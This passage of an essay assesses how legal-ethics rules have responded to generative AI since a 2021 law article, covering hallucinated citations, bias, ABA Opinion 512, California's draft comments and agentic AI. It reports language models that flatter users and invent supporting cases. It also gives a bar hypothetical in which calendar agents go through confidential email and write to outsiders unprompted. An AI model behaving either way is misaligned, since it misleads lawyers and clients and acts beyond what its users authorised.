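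Those rates are now out of date. Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or if the source it cited did not support it, so a 33% rate does not mean that a third of the answers cited imaginary cases. GPT-4 without a legal database had a higher rate, 43%.

In October 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, found that ChatGPT and three legal research tools outscored a group of lawyers on 200 questions. The AI tools scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Westlaw and Lexis did not take part, so the result doesn't show how much the products in the earlier study had improved.

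The specialist tool CoCounsel also came up in *United States v. Farris* (2026), in which a federal appeals court suspected that a lawyer had used AI for his briefs. Berman (2026) recounts in *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* that the first clue was the main brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results". UNC Law Library cites the case to show that tools with retrieval still hallucinate. A lawyer who has paid for a reputable product may feel entitled to check its output less, which makes the remaining errors more dangerous.

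### Arguing for new law

Cyphert thought GPT-3 would be little help in overturning precedent, but she underestimated what later models can do. Surden (2024), a law review article on language models, says that earlier systems made mistakes with basic facts and word choices, while newer ones can solve problems on abstract subjects. A model that can solve such problems is not limited to the arguments in old motions.

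There is some evidence for a milder version of her claim. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. They varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the reverse pattern. Prompts meant to make the model behave more like the judges failed. So at least one model leaned towards existing law when asked to decide a case. But an advocate asks a model for the best argument for one side, and a model may be able to write an argument well even if it would rule against it.

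A bigger danger for the inventive lawyer may be a model that agrees too readily. Virginia Lawyers Weekly quotes one commentator, Cope, who says models often fail when asked to support a legal claim that has no support. Another, Giuffrida, says they tend to affirm the user's point of view. A lawyer who wants to overturn precedent usually has little direct authority to cite, so a model is especially likely to supply an invented case that fits the argument exactly.

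All this evidence is thin. Posner and Saran tested one model, now outdated, on one imaginary appeal. A proper test would ask lawyers to challenge a settled rule with and without a current model, and have judges grade the briefs without knowing which lawyers had used it. Until someone runs such a test, Cyphert's prediction looks doubtful but has not been refuted.

### Bias in advice

Cyphert feared toxic language most, but it did not become the main problem with lawyers' use of AI. Courts have been fining lawyers for citing invented legal authorities rather than for racist language. Developers have trained later models to avoid slurs and open insults, and a lawyer would probably delete one before sending a letter.

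Prejudice did persist in a less visible form. In *What's in a Name?* (2024), Salinas, Haim and Nyarko asked GPT-4 and other models for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer for a car the person was selling, and changed only the name. The advice systematically disadvantaged people with names common among racial minorities and women, most of all those with names associated with Black women. The gaps largely disappeared when the question included a relevant number, such as an estimate of the car's value, but other kinds of detail did not reliably reduce them.

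A lawyer who asks a model what opening offer to make to a named opponent is asking much the same thing. Cyphert's remedy of reviewing each draft would not help much, because a low offer looks reasonable unless the lawyer can compare it with an offer to someone else. To find the bias, the lawyer would have to ask again with a different name, or leave the name out.

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found a similar split between what models write openly and what they do. The researchers gave models the same content in African American English and in standard American English and asked for judgements about the speaker. The models linked the African American English speakers with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical trials. The same models described Black people much more favourably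 when asked about them directly. Training on human feedback improved those descriptions without removing the hidden bias. This is a serious concern for Cyphert's imagined tenant, who would describe an eviction in their own dialect.

Cyphert was right that bias would last, but she looked for it mainly in offensive words. The lack of court cases about bias is weak evidence that it does little harm, because bias is harder to detect than a fabricated citation, which an opposing lawyer can discover in minutes. A client who receives slightly worse advice because of bias has nothing to compare it with.

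### Chatbots for people without lawyers

Cyphert's advice to keep GPT-3 away from the public has held up well, though again the main problem was accuracy. In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's AI services, to help business owners follow the city's rules. The Markup, a news outlet that investigates technology, tested it in March 2024. The chatbot's answers were polite but would have led people to break the law. It wrongly said that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers and that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

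Alaska's courts were more careful, which delayed their chatbot for people dealing with a dead relative's estate. They planned to spend three months on it but were still working on it more than a year later, NBC News reported in January 2026. In testing, the chatbot had suggested seeking help from alumni of a law school in Alaska, but the state has no law school.

The results were better when legal aid workers used the tools themselves. In *Generative AI and Legal Aid* (2024), Chien and Kim gave 91 of them paid AI tools for up to two months. About 90% reported being more productive, and three-quarters intended to keep using the tools. They mostly used them for lower-risk work such as summaries, first drafts and turning legal language into plain English. Self-reported productivity is weaker evidence than measured productivity, and the study does not show that more people got help. Still, the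 plain-English versions are close to what Cyphert hoped for, and a legal aid worker can check them before a client relies on them.

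## Did the profession change its rules as the article proposed?

The American Bar Association seems not to have amended its rules in response to generative AI, but it has interpreted them. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, which explains how the existing Model Rules apply to lawyers who use the technology. Cyphert hadn't considered asking for an opinion, which turned out to be quicker than amending the rules. The opinion came 20 months after ChatGPT's release, while the amendments most like hers, in California, are still drafts.

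### The ABA's opinion

The committee's standard for competence is roughly the one Cyphert settled on. Lawyers don't have to become experts, but they need a reasonable understanding of what a particular tool can do and where it fails.

The committee is more lenient than Cyphert about checking. She wanted a person to review everything GPT-3 wrote, whereas the committee thinks the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of contracts, and found them accurate, may not need to reread the rest. This is sensible for a large document review, where reading everything would cancel out the savings, but a small sample is weak evidence of accuracy. If a tool gets one summary in twenty wrong, there is about a 36% chance that a sample of 20 will contain no mistakes.

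The committee is stricter about court filings. Lawyers must make sure that the authorities they cite exist and support the argument, because they owe courts candour and may not bring frivolous claims.

On supervision, the committee refers to "others in the law office using the technology" and to outside companies that provide it. The Office of Lawyer Disciplinary Counsel quotes the passage in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a set of slides for West Virginia lawyers. The passage is closer to the outsourcing concerns behind the 2012 changes than to Cyphert's theory that the program itself is a nonlawyer assistant. The opinion also covers confidentiality, communication with clients and fees, which she left out or set aside.

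In August 2026 a New York City Bar committee called for adding a national AI framework to the Model Rules, according to Law360's *NYC Bar Committee Calls For Nationwide AI Rules Framework*. The request suggests that the ABA had not already amended the rules to cover AI. Meanwhile, states have issued their own guidance. The Florida Bar published an opinion in January 2024, before the ABA did, and Ohio's Board of Professional Conduct now has a guide, according to Court News Ohio's *Law and AI*. A lawyer who practises in several states may therefore face different standards in each.

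### California's draft comments

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court told the State Bar to consider moving its 2023 guidance on generative AI into the comments on the state's ethics rules. The court wanted to make sure lawyers knew about the guidance, and Cyphert gave a similar reason for amending comments. The bar drafted changes to the comments on six rules: 1.1 (competence), 1.4 (communication), 1.6 (confidentiality), 3.3 (candour to courts), 5.1 (managing other lawyers) and 5.3 (nonlawyer assistants). The text of the rules would stay the same.

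California's proposed comment on Rule 1.1 would not include the compulsory courses or the advice on relying on experts that Cyphert wanted, as far as the bar's summaries show. The first version, from March 2026, required a lawyer to "independently review, verify and exercise professional judgment" on any output used for a client, according to ABA Journal's *State Bar of California proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules*. Cyphert's rule that a person must review everything is very similar, though she derived it from the duty to supervise.

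The bar weakened its proposed duty to verify after the first round of public comments. Under the June version, summarized in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lawyers must exercise professional judgment about what they put into a tool and what comes out. The explicit duty to verify now covers only legal authorities, whether the lawyer cites them to a court, a client or anyone else. For citations to a court, the lawyer must also check that real cases are not misstated or taken out of context. This duty is narrower than Cyphert's rule, but it explicitly requires the check that would have stopped the brief in *Mata*. It would not by itself have caught the invented police testimony in New Mexico.

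The draft comment on Rule 5.3 differs most from hers. It would call for lawyers to instruct and supervise their human assistants in the use of AI, rather than supervise the AI itself. The state's rule still has "Nonlawyer Assistants" in its title, so her argument from the ABA's change of title never applied there. The draft does address a situation she overlooked, in which an employee drafts a motion with AI before the lawyer knows about it.

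California expects lawyers to supervise the software under the duty of competence, rather than under Rule 5.3 as Cyphert proposed. This appears in a footnote on "technological agents" in the state bar's updated guidance, which the bar's trustees approved in May after Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) presented it in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*. West Virginia does apply Rule 5.3. Its disciplinary counsel cites the change to the rule's title, which the state adopted in 2015, and reads the rule as covering nonlawyers "whether human or not". Both states require a lawyer to check the draft, but California's approach seems better because it doesn't depend on treating a program as a kind of employee.

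None of the California drafts is in force. The first public comment period closed on May 4, 2026, and the second on August 6. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another, open until January 12, 2027, and any change would then need the California Supreme Court's approval. If the court adopts the draft comments to the rules, they would serve as guidance on the rules, not as a basis for discipline. Florida's Supreme Court acted earlier, in 2024, but only added short references to generative AI to several comments.

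### Confidentiality, disclosure and fees

Opinion 512 fills the largest gap in Cyphert's article. Under the opinion, a lawyer needs the client's informed consent before putting information about the case into a tool that learns from what its users enter, since the tool might later reveal it to someone else. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.

California's June draft would define "reveal" in Rule 1.6 to include exposing confidential information to an AI tool when there is a substantial risk that the information will be misused. The lawyer would have to consider whether the provider keeps the data or trains on it, how secure it is, and who else could see it. Under that test, a lawyer would have to find out what OpenAI would do with a firm's contracts before following Cyphert's suggestion to upload them to OpenAI's website.

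There is less agreement on what lawyers should tell clients. West Virginia's disciplinary counsel says lawyers should get a client's informed consent, confirmed in writing, before using generative AI. The ABA's committee requires lawyers to discuss their AI use with clients only in some circumstances, such as when the client asks, when client information goes into the tool, or when the output will influence an important decision. California's March draft would have made lawyers inform clients if AI posed a significant risk or materially affected the work. The June draft requires them only to evaluate what they should tell clients, given factors such as the novelty of the technology and the client's sophistication.

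West Virginia's standard is the clearest, but now that Westlaw has a generative assistant, lawyers might need a client's approval for ordinary legal research. California's latest version, by contrast, leaves so much to the lawyer's judgment that a client would struggle to show that the lawyer had made the wrong decision.

The authorities mostly agree on fees. Under Opinion 512, a lawyer may charge for 15 minutes spent entering information into an AI tool and for reviewing the draft, but generally not for learning to use the tool. The New York State Bar Association has likewise told lawyers not to bill for time that AI saved them, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. Roy Simon, whom Cyphert quoted on excessive charges for quick AI work, belonged to the group behind the association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*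 (2026), which the association approved on October 31.

These rules partly support Cyphert's hope of lower bills when lawyers charge by the hour. If a ten-hour draft now takes two hours, the client should pay a fifth as much, unless the firm raises its rates. The rules are less clear about flat fees. The ABA's committee warns that charging the same flat fee for much quicker work may be unreasonable. California's guidance suggests that lawyers consider flat fees and build the time savings into "competitive rates". Neither the ABA nor California specifies how much of the saving should go to the client.

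*Generative AI, Plagiarism, and Copyright Infringement in Legal Documents* (Cyphert, 2024) considers a different risk, that lawyers who file text written by AI could face discipline for plagiarism or liability for copyright infringement. Cyphert thinks discipline is unlikely, mainly because lawyers routinely copy standard forms, but courts and disciplinary agencies have reached surprisingly different conclusions about plagiarism. Copyright liability may also be unlikely, but it is possible because models sometimes reproduce text word for word.

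Cyphert explains the technical cause in a short piece in *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence with the Law*, a 2024 issue of The DTCWV Defender, a magazine for West Virginia defence lawyers. A model can "memorize" a passage from its training text and repeat it as if it were new. Checking citations won't catch this, since every citation in a copied passage may be correct. The lawyer would have to search for the wording itself. She also lists confidentiality and made-up facts among the well-known problems, two dangers that her 2021 article had missed.

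### Software that acts

Cyphert's safeguard of having a person read each draft works less well for agentic AI. Such software carries out multi-step tasks with little human direction, so it may do something harmful before there is a draft to read.

The Florida Bar is considering an opinion on agentic AI. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, quotes the opinion's example of a lawyer who gives an agent broad access and asks it to manage a calendar. The agent might assign other agents to review the lawyer's email, record meetings, notify the people invited and draft agendas. By the time the lawyer reads an agenda, the agents may already have gone through confidential messages and written to people outside the firm.

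Under the proposal, AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgment. Clients should know when they are communicating with a program and when an agent is recording their conversations with their lawyer. Lawyers should also warn clients that attorney-client privilege may not protect the clients' own chats with a third party's AI.

The bans on depositions and negotiation are easy to follow, but the general category is less clear. For example, an agent that decides which emails a lawyer needs to see is arguably exercising judgment about the case. The bar's ethics committee is due to vote the week of December 7, 2026, and a final vote would probably follow in the spring.

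California's draft comments don't specifically address agents, according to the bar's summary, even though the court had asked the bar to consider them. Critics have objected to the omission. The bar instead covered agents in its guidance, which requires more oversight as a system becomes more autonomous and prohibits lawyers from letting AI file documents or communicate with a court on its own. Guidance is easier to revise than a comment, which helps when the technology changes quickly. But the court had asked about comments because it wanted lawyers to be aware of the guidance, and leaving agents out of the comments makes that less likely. New York's new guidelines have a separate section on agents.

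### Courses and bias

Cyphert's proposal for compulsory courses has made modest progress in the states, though the requirements mostly cover technology in general. Florida and North Carolina already had such requirements when she wrote. Since 2023 New York has required an hour on cybersecurity, privacy and data protection every two years, and California now requires an hour on technology every three years. Neither state requires the hour to cover AI. One hour every three years is also very little for a subject that went from GPT-3 to autonomous agents in about five years.

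California has also tried a cheaper method. In March 2026 the bar emailed every lawyer it licenses about their duties and AI hallucinations. An email spares small practices the training costs that worried Cyphert, but lawyers can ignore it more easily than a course they need to keep their licence.

Her proposed comment on bias has had less success. The California drafts leave the state's rule against discrimination unchanged, and the bar deals with biased output in its guidance. New York's guidelines put bias alongside reliability, directly after competence, while West Virginia's disciplinary counsel treats it as part of diligence. These placements suit it better than Rule 8.4(g), which covers discrimination, not carelessness. Bias remains a concern, however. Katz (2026), in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers*, reports that reducing it was one of the New York association's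 stated aims.

Rule 8.4(g) is still contested. New York adopted a version in 2022. The next year a federal appeals court threw out a challenge to Pennsylvania's version because the lawyer had no standing to sue. In 2024 another appeals court let a challenge to Connecticut's version go ahead. Neither court decided whether such rules are constitutional. Some states don't want the rule at all, so a comment on AI attached to it would probably have reached fewer lawyers than one attached to the rule on competence.

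### The case against more rules

Andrew Perlman, who worked on the ABA's 2012 changes, disagrees with much of this effort. In *The Legal Ethics of Generative AI* (2024), he argues that the Model Rules already allow careful use of the technology. He says it is ill-advised for judges to issue standing orders on AI, which set requirements for everyone filing in their courts. He thinks competence may eventually require lawyers to use generative AI, much as it now requires them to use email and online research.

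Judge Brantley Starr in Texas was the first federal judge to issue an order of this kind. Lawyers had to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted language using "print reporters or traditional legal databases". A lawyer who followed the order would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*. But federal lawyers already vouch for their filings under Rule 11, and orders that differ from judge to judge are easy to break by accident. In Florida, whoever signs a pleading vouches for the authorities in it. That rule is simpler because it focuses on whether the authorities are sound.

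Perlman's view of competence has gained some support. The ABA's committee accepts that lawyers may eventually need generative AI to do certain tasks competently. West Virginia's disciplinary counsel says that lawyers may sometimes have to tell clients when they decide not to use AI, particularly if using it would benefit the client. Cyphert raised a similar possibility about fees but didn't pursue it.

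He is probably right that the main problem isn't a gap in the rules. The lawyers in *Mata* broke duties that already existed, and a new comment would not have helped a lawyer who never read it. This is also a reason to prefer the courses Cyphert proposes to the comments she proposes. The best argument for the comments is that they could specify what a lawyer should check, as California's draft does for citations.

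### Did the article influence anyone?

There is little sign that the profession changed its rules as the article proposed. The most likely place is West Virginia, whose Lawyer Disciplinary Board approved an ethics opinion on AI in June 2024. The disciplinary counsel's slides on that opinion contain the phrase "whether human or not" and the same argument as the article based on the title of Rule 5.3, but they don't mention Cyphert. The phrase was already in the 2019 ABA report that she cites, so the board could have found it there or in another bar's guidance.

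Lawyers in the state knew of Cyphert. She was writing for the defence lawyers' magazine while the board's draft was open for comment, and News and Sentinel's *Legal watchdog gives guidance on AI* (2024) quotes a talk she had given the year before, but doesn't connect her with the board's opinion. California's bar attributes its drafts to the court's letter and its own earlier guidance. Her agreement with parts of Opinion 512 is also weak evidence of influence, since she and the opinion apply the same rules to the same kind of software.
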